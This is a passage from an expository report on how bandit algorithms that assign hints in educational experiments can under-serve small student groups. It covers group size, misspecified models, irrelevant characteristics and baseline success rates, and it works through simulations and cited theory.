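In the other two scenarios, group size made almost no difference to the non-contextual bandit. The trend was not statistically significant in either the no-effect scenario (*p* = 0.264) or the shared-best scenario (*p* = 0.721). This is mostly because of how the pooled difference between conditions behaves. It stays at 0.2 whatever the minority's share in the no-effect scenario and in shared-best variants 1 and 3. As the minority grows from 10% to 50%, the difference rises from 0.22 to 0.30 in variant 2 and falls from 0.19 to 0.15 in variant 4. The test appears to have combined all four variants, so these opposite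 trends may have partly canceled out. Even in variants 2 and 4, A is the better condition for everyone, and a change of this size only makes the bandit somewhat faster or slower to find it.

An earlier simulation study, *Balancing Student Success and Inferring Personalized Effects in Dynamic Experiments* (Shaikh, Modiri and colleagues, 2019), compared uniform assignment with both kinds of bandit and reached a similar conclusion about prior knowledge. A non-contextual bandit may help one group, such as students with high prior knowledge, while hurting another. In the simulations, the contextual bandit improved outcomes for every subgroup. The two studies share two authors, Joseph Jay Williams and Anna Rafferty, so they aren't fully independent. But the result follows from averaging over groups with opposite needs, so it hardly depends on who ran the simulations.

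How often this happens in real courses depends on how often the best condition really differs between groups. Statisticians call this difference a *qualitative interaction*, and Prihar, Sales and Heffernan designed their bandit partly to detect such interactions. A designer who suspects one has a good reason to let the algorithm use the characteristic that defines the groups. Removing a sensitive characteristic from the data produces a bandit that ignores group membership, even though removing it may seem safer.

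### Why more students make it worse

In the split-best scenario, more data makes a bandit that ignores group membership more likely to give minority students the condition that is worse for them. Suppose the minority is 10% of students, and 50 students have tried each condition, with 29 successes for A and 21 for B. The next student has about a 5% chance of getting B. After 100 students in each condition, with 58 and 42 successes, the chance is about 1%. A is better on average, but a minority student who arrives at that point would do better with B and is almost certain to get A.

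This is consistent with the guarantee that regret under Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of students. For a non-contextual bandit, that guarantee measures regret against the best single condition for everybody. Regret measured against the best condition for each group grows in proportion to the number of students. Once the bandit has settled on A, each new minority student loses 0.2 successes in expectation. If an experiment with a 10% minority grew from 1,000 students to 10,000, the 900 additional minority students would lose about 180 successes in total.

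A longer burn-in period only postpones the problem. A minimum assignment probability reduces it slightly. If each condition must go to at least 10% of students, the share of minority students assigned to the condition that works best for them will settle at about 10% instead of near zero.

The harm is also difficult to discover afterwards, even if the researchers recorded group membership. In the class of 250, an analyst studying what works for the minority would compare about 4 minority students in B with 21 in A. The standard error of that comparison is about 0.27, larger than the true difference of 0.2. An even split of only 25 minority students would hardly do better, with a standard error of about 0.20. With 1,000 students, however, an even split would put about 50 minority students in each condition and reduce the standard error to 0.10. A bandit that had settled on A would add very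 few minority students to B as the class grew, so the comparison would remain imprecise.

### Wrong models that still give right answers

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generates the data. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) lists unobserved characteristics among the common causes. The non-contextual bandit is an unusual case because its two curves can describe the average success rates accurately but are wrong about the students in each group whenever the groups differ.

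Misestimating a group's success rates doesn't necessarily harm the group. With a 10% minority again, the pooled rates in the split-best scenario are 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, while the minority's true rates are 0.40 and 0.60. The pooled model therefore overestimates A by 0.18 and underestimates B by 0.18. In the first shared-best variant, the pooled rates are 0.62 and 0.42, and the minority's true rates are 0.80 and 0.60, so the model underestimates both conditions by 0.18. The errors are equally large in both scenarios, but in the shared-best case they cancel when A and B are compared, so the minority still gets the right condition.

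Theorists who study linear bandits often ask instead whether the error is small compared with the gap. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) cites a result of this kind. If the model's error, multiplied by the square root of the number of characteristics, is no larger than the gap, an algorithm given the size of the error can find a near-best option with relatively few trials. This condition is reassuring when it holds, but its failure doesn't prove that any students will be worse off. In the fourth shared-best variant, the pooled model underestimates the minority's chances by 0.27 and 0.36, far more than the minority's gap of 0.1, and still ranks the conditions correctly.

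Guo and Xu also prove that, as data accumulate, the assignment probabilities settle for three common kinds of non-contextual bandit, including Thompson sampling, if the pooled rates differ and every condition keeps a minimum probability. This stability makes the results easier to analyze and replicate, but in the split-best scenario it also means that repeating a long experiment would harm the same group again.

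Using a characteristic incorrectly can cause less predictable failures. In one of Guo and Xu's simulations, a characteristic had the value −4 for half the people and 1 for the other half. It was irrelevant to the rewards, since one option averaged 1/2 for everyone and the other averaged 1/12. The algorithm was LinUCB, a contextual bandit that predicts rewards with a linear equation and favors options whose predicted rewards are uncertain. Its equation only multiplied the characteristic by a learned weight. Because −4 and 1 have opposite signs, no weight can predict a positive reward for both groups.

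The 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps ended in two distinct patterns, each of which can sustain itself under this equation. If the algorithm mostly gives the good option to people with the value 1, it learns a positive weight, which predicts a negative reward for people with the value −4. They get the bad option, so the algorithm rarely collects the data that would correct the weight. The reverse can also happen, and which half of the population gets the bad option depends on chance. The example is artificial, and adding a constant to the equation would fix the problem, but it shows how a contextual bandit can treat two groups differently when their needs are identical.

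Thompson sampling can also settle on the worse condition if its model links the conditions' success rates. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes a version that chooses between two theories of how the options work, both of which may be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts success rates of 60% for the worked example and 30% for the first step, and the other predicts the reverse. The true rates are 50% and 58%. Giving students the hint that a theory rates higher then produces results that support that theory. The algorithm eventually commits to one theory, and early luck can make it the one that favors the worked example, which is the worse hint. If each theory's preferred hint instead produces evidence against that theory, the algorithm switches between hints forever. In both cases, regret grows in proportion to the horizon.

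*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) reports similar cycles in simulations. A contextual bandit with an incorrect linear model learned a nearly perfect assignment rule, but following that rule produced such lopsided data that its next model was poor. The poor model's mistakes produced more varied data, the model recovered, and the cycle began again. If this happened in a course, students' chances of a good assignment would depend on when they arrived.

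The non-contextual bandit with separate Beta curves avoids these problems because a result for one hint never changes the curve for the other. With one yes-or-no characteristic, the contextual bandit in Li and colleagues' simulations avoids the problem with LinUCB's equation by using a separate weight for each group under each condition. It can therefore represent any combination of success rates, including one in which each group does best under a different condition. But it has few results from which to estimate a small group's weights.

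## When the algorithm uses group membership but sees few members

A contextual bandit that uses group membership can give each group its own best condition once it has found out which condition that is. Finding out takes some bad assignments, and in a small group those fall on few students. The argument that each member of a small group therefore pays more rests on two premises:

1. The algorithm learns what works for a group mostly from that group's own members.
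2. The number of bad assignments it needs for this depends on the gap between the conditions, and hardly at all on the size of the group.

If both are true, a group of 25 students loses nearly as much in total as a group of 225, and each of its members is much more likely to get the worse condition.

### The cost per student

The simplest contextual bandit learns about each group only from that group's own students and results. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) describes one that runs a separate copy of an ordinary bandit for each context, which here means each group of students. No copy can avoid bad assignments, because each observes the reward only for the condition it assigned, a restriction that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls *bandit feedback*.

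The number of bad assignments depends mainly on the gap, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of results needed to detect it. Group size matters much less, since bad assignments, like regret, grow only with the logarithm of the number of students.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, restate a classic result by Lai and Robbins on the fewest bad assignments that a consistently good algorithm can achieve in the long run. For two conditions with success rates near 50%, it comes to approximately

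bad assignments ≈ ln *n* / (2 × gap²),

where *n* is the number of students in the group and ln is the natural logarithm. Each bad assignment costs the gap, so

*R*(*g*) ≈ ln *n* / (2 × gap), and regret per student ≈ ln *n* / (2 × gap × *n*).

Here is the formula for a class of 250 with a 10% minority and a gap of 0.2 in both groups:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Students (*n*) | 225 | 25 |
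| ln *n* | 5.42 | 3.22 |
| Bad assignments | 68 | 40 |
| Group regret | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Regret per student | 0.06 | 0.32 |

By this formula, the majority needs only 1.7 times as many bad assignments as the minority, despite having nine times as many students, so the minority's regret per student is more than five times the majority's. But the minority's figures can't be right, because they include 40 bad assignments in a group of 25 students and a regret of 0.32 per student, when a student who gets the worse condition loses only 0.2.

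### Groups too small for learning to finish

The formula fails for the minority because it describes the late part of a long experiment. Garivier and colleagues divide a bandit's regret into three phases. At first the algorithm assigns the conditions almost evenly, and regret grows in proportion to the number of students. In the second phase, a transition, the algorithm has enough results to detect differences between conditions. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, which many applications may never reach.

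As a rule of thumb, the first phase lasts for about as many students as the number of conditions divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For two conditions with success rates equally far above and below 50%, that gives:

| Gap | Approximate length of the first phase |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 students |
| 0.10 | 100 students |
| 0.05 | 400 students |

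A minority of 25 students with a gap of 0.2 would therefore run out of members at about the point where the algorithm starts to tell the conditions apart. With a gap of 0.05, a group of 225 would run out too.

Garivier and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how many students get the worse condition when an algorithm never does worse than uniform assignment on any problem. With success rates of 47.5% and 52.5%, such an algorithm must on average give the worse condition to at least a quarter of the first 25 students. The limit is weaker when the gap is wider, and with rates of 40% and 60% it no longer rules anything out once there are more than six students.

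Regret per student also has a ceiling. An algorithm that starts from even odds and has learned nothing yet gives half the students the worse condition, so it loses half the gap per student. As a group shrinks, its regret per student rises toward that level and then levels off. With a gap of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.1, and the formula exceeds it for any group with fewer than about 120 students. With a gap of 0.1, the formula exceeds the ceiling for groups with fewer than about 650. The formula is right that small groups lose more per student, but it can't be used to estimate how much more they lose in a class of ordinary size.

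In one set of simulations by Li and colleagues, students were equally likely to belong to either of two groups that needed different conditions, and group membership was the only student characteristic the contextual bandit used. Among the first 50 students, when each group had about 25 members, 61% got their best condition. Among the last 50 of 250 students, when each group had between 100 and 125 members, 88% did.

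If a group of 225 students followed the same curve, at least 76% of them would receive the optimal assignment, even if the rate did not improve between the 25th and the 100th member. At most about 90% would receive it, even if every assignment after the 125th were optimal. Regret per student would then be between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with 0.08 for a group that stopped at 25 members. The smaller group would therefore lose 1.6 to 4 times as much per student, a substantial disadvantage but less than the formula's factor of five.

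### Borrowing results from other groups

An algorithm can learn about a small group faster if it also uses the majority's results. Suppose 10 minority students and 90 majority students have tried a hint. The standard error is about 15 percentage points for the minority's success rate and about 5 for the majority's. If the designer knew that the groups' true rates differed by no more than 5 points, the majority's results would give a better estimate of the minority's rate than the minority's own results. If the rates could differ by 40 points, the majority's results might be badly misleading. Researchers call the harm from such misleading data *negative transfer*.

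In *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) work out when a learner benefits from using other learners' data. In their model, several learners choose among the same conditions at the same time, and each condition's success rate differs by at most *ε* between any two learners. Their example is a set of robots that each pick cognitive training games for one person with dementia. A robot that learns alone has regret of order ln *T*/gap, as in the formula for separate groups.

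If the gap is more than five times *ε*, a condition that is worse for one learner is worse for all of them. The learners can then share the work of discovering this, which in the best case divides their combined regret by nearly the number of learners. With a gap of 0.2, the success rates of two groups of students would have to differ by less than 4 percentage points to meet this requirement.

At the other extreme, if *ε* is at least four times the gap, borrowing can't help much, even when the learners are identical. A good algorithm still has to rule out the possibility that one learner is an exception, and only that learner's own results can do that. So how much a minority gains from the majority's data depends on both how similar the groups are and what the designer can safely assume beforehand.

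In this model every learner makes one choice per round, so they all have the same amount of data. *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics* (2021) considers learners with unequal amounts of data and finds that those with little data gain the most from sharing. The result assumes that the learners differ in only a few of the parameters that determine their rewards. A minority that responds differently from other students to only one kind of hint might fit that assumption.

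Sharing data between groups doesn't ensure that the small group benefits. According to Baek and Farias, an algorithm that minimizes total regret explores on the people who lose least from it. When the algorithm uses a linear model of people's characteristics, a group may even be worse off than if the algorithm had learned only from that group's data.

### The minority in the simulated classes

The contextual bandit in Li and colleagues' simulations has to learn from the data whether the groups differ. In all three scenarios, minority students were assigned their optimal condition less often as their share of the class shrank. The fitted trend implies an optimal-assignment rate about 11 percentage points lower when the minority makes up 10% of the class than when it makes up half.

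This happened even in the no-effect and shared-best scenarios, where a non-contextual bandit serves both groups equally well. In those scenarios, the contextual bandit puts the minority at a disadvantage by allowing for a difference in needs that doesn't exist.

In the split-best scenario, using group membership clearly helps the minority, but not by much. The table applies the rates for a 10% minority to a class of 250, where about 25 students belong to the minority. Their success rate is 60% under the condition that suits them and 40% under the other.

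| Assignment | Optimal-assignment rate | Minority students in their best condition | Expected successes among 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contextual bandit | 15% | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| Contextual bandit, five characteristics | 48.5% | 12.1 | 12.4 |
| Uniform assignment | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Contextual bandit, one characteristic | 57% | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| Perfect assignment | 100% | 25 | 15 |

With one characteristic, the contextual bandit assigns minority students to their best condition 57% of the time, compared with 15% for the bandit that ignores the group and 50% for uniform assignment. For the 25 minority students, that means about two more expected successes than with the non-contextual bandit, but less than half a success more than with uniform assignment. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from not treating minority students like the majority, and an ordinary randomized experiment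 would have been almost as good for them.

The 57% is also close to the 61% that the two equal groups achieved when each had about 25 members. The 225 classmates with the opposite need made only a small difference, which supports the premise that a contextual bandit learns about a group mostly from its own members. The four-point gap may come from any weights that both groups share in the algorithm's model, because the majority's results would push those weights in the wrong direction for the minority.

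With five characteristics, four of which had no effect on anything, the minority's rate dropped by 8.5 points to just under half, no better than a coin flip. The drop was about half as large in the other two scenarios. Averaged over all minority sizes, adding the four characteristics lowered the balanced rate by 11 points in the split-best scenario and by 5.5 to 8.3 points in the others.

A rate below 50% means that the algorithm somewhat favored the wrong condition for the minority, which slow learning alone can't explain. The likely reason is that when the algorithm uses more characteristics, the majority's preference has more influence on its predictions for minority students. Suppose one irrelevant characteristic is which of two prerequisite courses a student took. Nine out of ten students from either course belong to the majority and do better with condition A, so the algorithm may give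 both courses a small positive weight for A and a small negative weight for B.

Suppose the algorithm does this for all four irrelevant characteristics, with weights of 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. A minority student then starts with a sum of 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, which correspond to predicted success rates of 55% and 45%. The weight for minority membership has to offset this difference before the algorithm favors B, and the algorithm has only about 25 students' results from which to learn that weight.

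### Characteristics that make no difference

Irrelevant characteristics can also lead the algorithm to treat students differently when it should treat them alike. Suppose 40 students have each received one of two hints, and half of them took each of two prerequisite courses. That leaves about ten students for each combination of hint and course. The success rate of ten students has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so one hint can easily look much better for students from one course by chance. A bandit immediately starts favoring that hint for those students and is slow to correct the mistake.

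Li and colleagues measured the effect with characteristics that divided the class evenly. They compared students who had the same value for the first characteristic and differed only in the irrelevant ones, and measured the largest difference in their probability of getting a given condition after 250 students. This difference averaged between 9.8 and 15.6 percentage points with two characteristics, and between 63.7 and 86.6 points with ten. With a difference of 80 points, one student might have a 90% chance of getting the better hint while a classmate with identical needs has a 10% chance.

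These figures describe extreme cases, and most pairs of students would differ by less. Part of the increase comes from having more profiles among which to find a large difference, since one irrelevant yes-or-no characteristic creates two profiles and nine create 512. The differences are still arbitrary, and no student could guess from the description of the system that, for example, the choice of prerequisite course was affecting which hint appeared.

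This kind of harm can affect a group of any size but is more likely to affect a small one. If 10% of students have a certain characteristic, the algorithm has one-ninth as many results for them as for the rest. The standard error of their success rate is therefore about three times as large, so chance differences are larger too.

Each irrelevant characteristic by itself does little harm to the class as a whole, lowering the optimal-assignment rate among 250 students by about 1.4 percentage points in the no-effect scenario. But the contextual bandit was slow to catch up. The last 50 of its 1,000 students did about as well as the average of all 1,000 students under the non-contextual bandit.

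Extra characteristics did more harm in the split-best scenario. With ten characteristics, only one of which mattered, 53% of the first 50 students and 68% of the last 50 (out of 250) got their best condition. With one characteristic, the figures were 61% and 88%.

A characteristic can predict success very well without affecting which condition is best for a student. For example, previous test scores may predict which students will finish their homework but not which hint would help them. Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2017) argue in *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* that such characteristics are especially troublesome early in an experiment. They simulated people with 102 characteristics and three conditions. Two characteristics affected which condition was best, 51 changed the outcome by the same amount under every condition, and 49 had no effect on the outcome.

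They then compared two ways of fitting the algorithm's model. Ridge regression keeps every characteristic but shrinks its weight, while LASSO sets many of the weights to zero. The two methods predicted outcomes equally well on data from 1,000 randomly assigned people, but LASSO had clearly lower regret when used in a Thompson sampling algorithm that assigned the same number of people. Ridge regression used all the characteristics from the beginning, which made the assignment probabilities more extreme and variable, and so made later estimates noisier.

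A model's predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will assign students. LASSO isn't a safe remedy for a small group, because it drops characteristics that have no clear effect in the data. With only a few minority students, it may drop group membership even if their needs are different.

### Which characteristics to include

Designers therefore risk under-serving a small minority if they leave a student characteristic that matters out of the algorithm or include one that doesn't.

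According to *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, using a student characteristic to assign conditions can improve on giving every student the same condition, whichever is best overall, only if the effect of switching from one condition to the other is positive for some values of the characteristic and negative for others. If a hint raises success by 5 points for one group and 30 for another, both groups should get it, so using group membership would not improve the assignment.

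When an experiment has two conditions and the same one is better in every group, a more accurate model that includes group membership generally doesn't help the algorithm find that condition sooner. The pooled difference between the conditions is a weighted average of the groups' differences, so those differences can't all be larger than it. Dividing the students by group therefore leaves less data for each comparison without making the comparisons easier overall. Li and colleagues allow for exceptions when one group's success rate is close to 0% or 100%, and for experiments with more conditions or other kinds of outcome.

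The costs of the two mistakes are unequal. In the simulations with evenly divided characteristics and 250 students, using characteristics lowered the optimal-assignment rate by 5 to 6 percentage points when the best condition was the same for everyone. It raised the rate by 27 points when the best condition differed. (Both figures adjust for the number of characteristics.) If *q* is the probability that the best condition differs, *B* the benefit of using the characteristic in that case and *C* the cost of using it otherwise, including it pays on average if

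*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 27 and *C* = 5.5, the threshold is 17%. This assumes that all wrong assignments are equally harmful.

A small minority has its own threshold because both *B* and *C* are larger for that group. For a 10% minority, *B* is 42 points, the difference between 57% and 15%. If *C* were 20 points, the threshold would be 32%. A characteristic could then be worth including for the class as a whole but not for the minority it was meant to serve. The calculation applies to one characteristic at a time. A designer who includes five characteristics, each with a 20% chance of mattering, should expect four to be irrelevant.

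*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* offers evidence on how often the best condition really differs between students. It used data from about 420,000 students who received help at random to examine 7,458 hints, explanations and other kinds of help that the CK-12 system shows after a wrong answer. The researchers first tested whether the effect of each kind of help, compared with no help, varied with 20 student characteristics, such as estimated ability, response time and past use of the system. The effect varied detectably with estimated ability in 8.0% of cases when the outcome was the student's ability estimate at the end of the session, and in 0.9% when it was success on the second attempt.

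Differences that called for giving students different help were far rarer. The researchers compared a personalized rule with giving everyone the help that was best on average. The personalized rule did significantly better in three cases for success on the second attempt and in one case for the final ability estimate, but in no case for session completion or the combined measure that the system optimizes.

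Four cases among thousands is far fewer than one in six, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A typical piece of help had a few hundred results, so the tests could detect only fairly large benefits and may have missed smaller ones. Most of the questions tested recall of facts, and the researchers suggest that students may differ more in how they respond to help with questions that require deep understanding. None of the 20 characteristics was demographic. The result is good evidence against adding characteristics just because they are available, but it doesn't rule out that a particular group needs a particular kind of help.

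Li and colleagues advise including only characteristics that past evidence suggests will change the effect of the conditions. They suggest starting with a few and adding more as data accumulate. Strictly, the evidence should show that a characteristic changes which condition is best, not just the size of the effect.

Such evidence is hard to get for a small group. An ordinary randomized experiment needs about 190 members of the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2. If the group makes up 10% of students, the experiment needs about 1,900 students in all, or nearly eight courses of 250.

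## Baseline success rates and variance

The estimate of 190 students is based on success rates near 50%. If the conditions worked for 75% and 95% of a group, the gap would still be 0.2, but about 100 students would be enough to detect it. Two groups of the same size with the same gap can therefore differ in how much evidence a bandit needs from them. Success rates also affect how the bandit responds to a group's first few results, when luck matters most.

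### Noise in a yes-or-no outcome

If each student succeeds with probability *q*, the variance of the outcome is *q*(1 − *q*). It is largest at *q* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At 0.1 or 0.9 it is 0.09, and at 0.05 or 0.95 it is less than 0.05. With 25 students, the standard error of a success rate is 10 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only about 4 points if it is 95%. A difference of 10 points is easier to detect in the second case.

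The result by Lai and Robbins that gave the earlier formula for rates near 50% also covers other rates. Write *q* for the success rate of the worse condition and *p* for that of the better one. In the long run, any algorithm that performs consistently well must give the worse condition to at least about

ln *T* / KL(*q*, *p*) students, where KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

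If the bandit learns about each group separately, *T* is the number of students in the group. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence that one student in the worse condition provides that the condition is not as good as the better one. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that Thompson sampling with flat starting curves achieves this minimum for yes-or-no outcomes.

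Here is the bound for a group of 1,000 students and a gap of 0.10 at three different baselines:

| | Low baseline | Middle baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 5% and 15% | 45% and 55% | 85% and 95% |
| KL | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| Students in the worse condition | 136 | 344 | 98 |
| Group regret | 14 | 34 | 10 |

The middle group needs the most bad assignments because its outcomes vary the most. The number of bad assignments is inversely proportional to the KL divergence, which for small gaps is roughly the squared gap divided by twice the variance. For a given gap, the number therefore rises in proportion to the variance.

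Outcomes are equally noisy in the groups with low and high success rates, but adaptive assignment identifies the better condition faster in the high group. When the two conditions have success rates of 85% and 95%, the worse one fails three times as often as the better one, so each failure is strong evidence against it. When the rates are 5% and 15%, both conditions usually fail, so each failure is weak evidence, and the evidence against the worse condition is mostly its lack of successes.

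Like the earlier formula, this bound describes long experiments, so the counts are better for comparing groups than for predicting what will happen in a course.

### Early luck

A high baseline success rate can disadvantage a group at the start of an experiment. In a hypothetical example, Thompson sampling starts with a flat curve for each condition, and the first five students all get the same condition and succeed. That condition's curve becomes Beta(6, 1), with a mean of 6/7, while the untried condition's curve stays flat. The chance that the untried condition produces the higher draw is 1 − 6/7, or 1 in 7. If all five students had failed, the first condition's curve would be Beta(1, 6) and the chance would be 6 in 7.

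A group that usually succeeds therefore tends to stay with whatever it tried first, even if the other condition is better. A group that usually fails keeps switching. The table shows how often the first five students would all get the same condition, if the algorithm updated after each result:

| Success rates | All five get the worse condition | All five get the better condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
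| 45% and 55% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 85% and 95% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Uniform assignment, any rates | 3.1% | 3.1% |

In about one course in eight, the first five students in the high-baseline group all get the worse condition. But in slightly more courses the first five all get the better one, so the group doesn't necessarily do worse on average. The third student, for example, has a 53.3% chance of getting the better condition in the high-baseline group and a 52.6% chance in the low-baseline group. At this stage, the high baseline clearly increases how much courses differ from one another.

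The extreme case is a group in which everyone succeeds under both conditions. If *n*₁ students have had the first condition and *n*₂ the second, the next student gets the first with probability (*n*₁ + 1)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 2). This is equivalent to repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one ball of each color, and returning it with another ball of the same color. In the long run, the first condition's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so in one course out of five, one condition would get more than 90% of the students. If everyone failed, the algorithm would favor the condition with fewer students, and each condition's share would approach one half.

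In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) simulated 10,000 choices between two identical options and repeated the simulation 20,000 times. Under Thompson sampling, one option could receive almost none or almost all of the choices. The split stayed near one half only when success rates were near zero. They call the uneven outcome *incomplete learning*. It didn't occur with UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average result so far, with larger bonuses for options with fewer results, and picks the option with the highest total.

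An uneven split can harm students only if one condition is better than the other. The risk is that the better condition gets poor results at the start by chance. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives a textbook example of a "greedy" algorithm that never explores and begins with one result for each option. If the better option fails and the worse one succeeds, the algorithm chooses the worse one forever.

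Thompson sampling can always recover from an unlucky start, but how quickly depends on the baseline success rate. Suppose the better condition failed on its only trial, while 20 students have had the worse condition and succeeded at its usual rate. If the worse condition succeeds 5% of the time and the better one 15%, the next student has an 83% chance of getting the better condition. With rates of 45% and 55%, the chance is 31%, and with 85% and 95%, it is 4%. At that last rate, a group of 25 could easily finish the course before anyone tried the better condition again. But such a start is rare in the high-baseline group, because the better condition fails on its first trial only 5% of the time.

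*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) supports the idea that unusually large losses start this way. It proves that algorithms designed to minimize expected regret have a small but non-negligible chance of very high regret. The most likely cause is that the best option gives below-average rewards the first few times it is tried, so the algorithm wrongly rates it as inferior. More exploration makes very high regret less likely but raises expected regret.

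Medical researchers encountered a similar problem with urn designs, in which each patient's result changes the mix of balls that determines later patients' treatments. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) attributes the failure of a well-known trial of ECMO, a life-support technique, mainly to the small sample and the urn rule, whose assignments varied greatly by chance and depended on the urn's starting mix.

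The starting curve plays the same role in Thompson sampling. A flat curve has a mean of 0.5, which is pessimistic for a group with success rates of 85% and 95% and optimistic for one with rates of 5% and 15%. In simulations by Rafferty and colleagues, at least 99% of students ended up in one condition in 8% of experiments with a pessimistic start, 2% with a neutral start and 1% with an optimistic start. This never happened under uniform assignment. With the pessimistic start, the experiments detected a real difference only 53% of the time.

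Those figures combine yes-or-no outcomes with continuous scores, and the success rates in the yes-or-no simulations were always centered on 50%. The figures therefore don't directly measure what happens to a group with a high baseline, but they suggest that a starting curve that suits one group can be risky for another. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, show how much a poor start can increase regret in a simplified setting. If the algorithm initially gives the truth a small probability *p*, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(*T*/*p*), so making *p* four times smaller would double it. A designer who knows that a group usually succeeds about 90% of the time could therefore start that group's curves above 90%.

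### Ceilings and floors

The comparisons so far have used a gap of 0.10, but groups with very high or very low success rates often have smaller gaps. If 98% of students finish their homework with the worse hint, the better hint can add at most two percentage points. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*. There can also be a *floor effect*, where a task is so hard that almost everyone fails and the choice of hint may make little difference.

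Odds give a simple way to model both effects. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Suppose the better hint always multiplies the odds by 2.25. The table shows what this means for four groups of 10,000 students each, a size at which the long-run bound is more informative:

| Success rates | Gap | Students in the worse condition | Group regret | Regret per student if the split stays even |
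|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 251 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.20 | 114 | 23 | 0.10 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 207 | 21 | 0.05 |
| 95% and 97.7% | 0.027 | 744 | 20 | 0.014 |

In these large groups, the baseline hardly affects total regret, because a smaller gap puts more students in the worse condition but each of them loses less. The last column is more relevant for a small group that the algorithm has little data on. With an even split, 25 students with success rates near the middle would lose a total of 2.5 successes, while 25 students near the ceiling would lose about a third of one success. A low optimal-assignment rate therefore matters much less for students near the ceiling.

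An algorithm cannot under-serve a group on an outcome that all its students achieve under every condition. In one problem set that Li and colleagues took from ASSISTments, all 34 students in the highest quarter by earlier performance finished their homework, whichever condition they were assigned, so both conditions were optimal for them. But homework completion is a coarse measure, and most other students finished too. Li and colleagues therefore also looked at whether students finished quickly, which can reveal differences that completion hides. Researchers should check that the outcome leaves room for improvement before concluding that a strong group has nothing to lose.

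A ceiling in one group can also make group membership useful to the algorithm, even when both groups need the same condition. Suppose a majority of 225 students always succeeds, while a minority of 25 has success rates of 40% and 60% under the two conditions. The pooled rates are 94% and 96%, because the majority's results dilute the difference without giving any information about which condition is better. By the rule of thumb for the first, near-even phase of an experiment, a non-contextual bandit would need about 440 students to get past that phase, which is more than the whole class. A bandit that used only the minority's results would need about 25.

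### Large and small groups with high and low baselines

Now consider a class with 225 majority and 25 minority students, in which the bandit learns about each group separately. The gap is 0.10 in both groups. Either group could have success rates of 85% and 95% (a high baseline) or 5% and 15% (a low baseline). The table gives the number of successes to expect if all of a group's students got the worse condition, if half did, or if none did:

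| Group | All in the worse condition | Even split | All in the better condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-baseline minority | 21.3 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Low-baseline minority | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| High-baseline majority | 191.3 | 202.5 | 213.8 |
| Low-baseline majority | 11.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |

At either baseline, assignment stays nearly even for very roughly the first 30 to 40 students. All the students in a minority group of 25 will have been assigned before this phase ends, while most of the majority group will be assigned after it.

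For a minority group with a high baseline success rate, the result depends heavily on luck. Assignment will quickly favor the better condition in some courses and the worse one in others. There may be too few failures to correct a mistake, since only about four of the 25 students are expected to fail even under the worse condition. The harm is limited, though, because putting the entire group in the worse condition produces 1.25 fewer expected successes than an even split.

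A low-baseline minority is more likely to be split almost evenly between the conditions. With even assignment, there is about a 35% chance that none of its first ten students succeeds, and until one does, the algorithm keeps assigning students to whichever condition it has tried less. The group is therefore fairly unlikely to end up almost entirely in the worse condition, but it gains little from adaptive assignment. Its potential gain is the same in percentage points as the high-baseline minority's, but larger relative to its baseline, since the better condition triples its success rate.

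A high-baseline majority can have the same bad luck at the start, but it has many more students left to recover with. In the long run, it also needs fewer bad assignments than a low-baseline majority. The low-baseline majority starts slowly and then improves, because 225 students produce enough successes to tell the conditions apart. Group size matters more than baseline in this example because both majorities have time to benefit from what the algorithm learns, while the minorities have little.

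The four shared-best scenarios of Li and colleagues allow a partial check. The majority's success rates are always 60% and 40%, and the minority's vary. The last two columns apply the long-run bound to groups of equal size, with the majority's value set to 1:

| Variant | Minority's success rates | KL | Students in the worse condition, relative to majority | Group regret, relative to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
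| 1 | 80% and 60% | 0.105 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 80% and 40% | 0.382 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 70% and 50% | 0.087 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 90% and 80% | 0.044 | 1.83 | 0.91 |

In the first three variants, the minority should be easier to learn about than the majority. The fourth variant is a pure ceiling effect. The better condition multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 in both groups, but the gap in success rates between conditions is half as large for the minority. In all four variants, the minority would lose less in total than the majority if the two groups were the same size.

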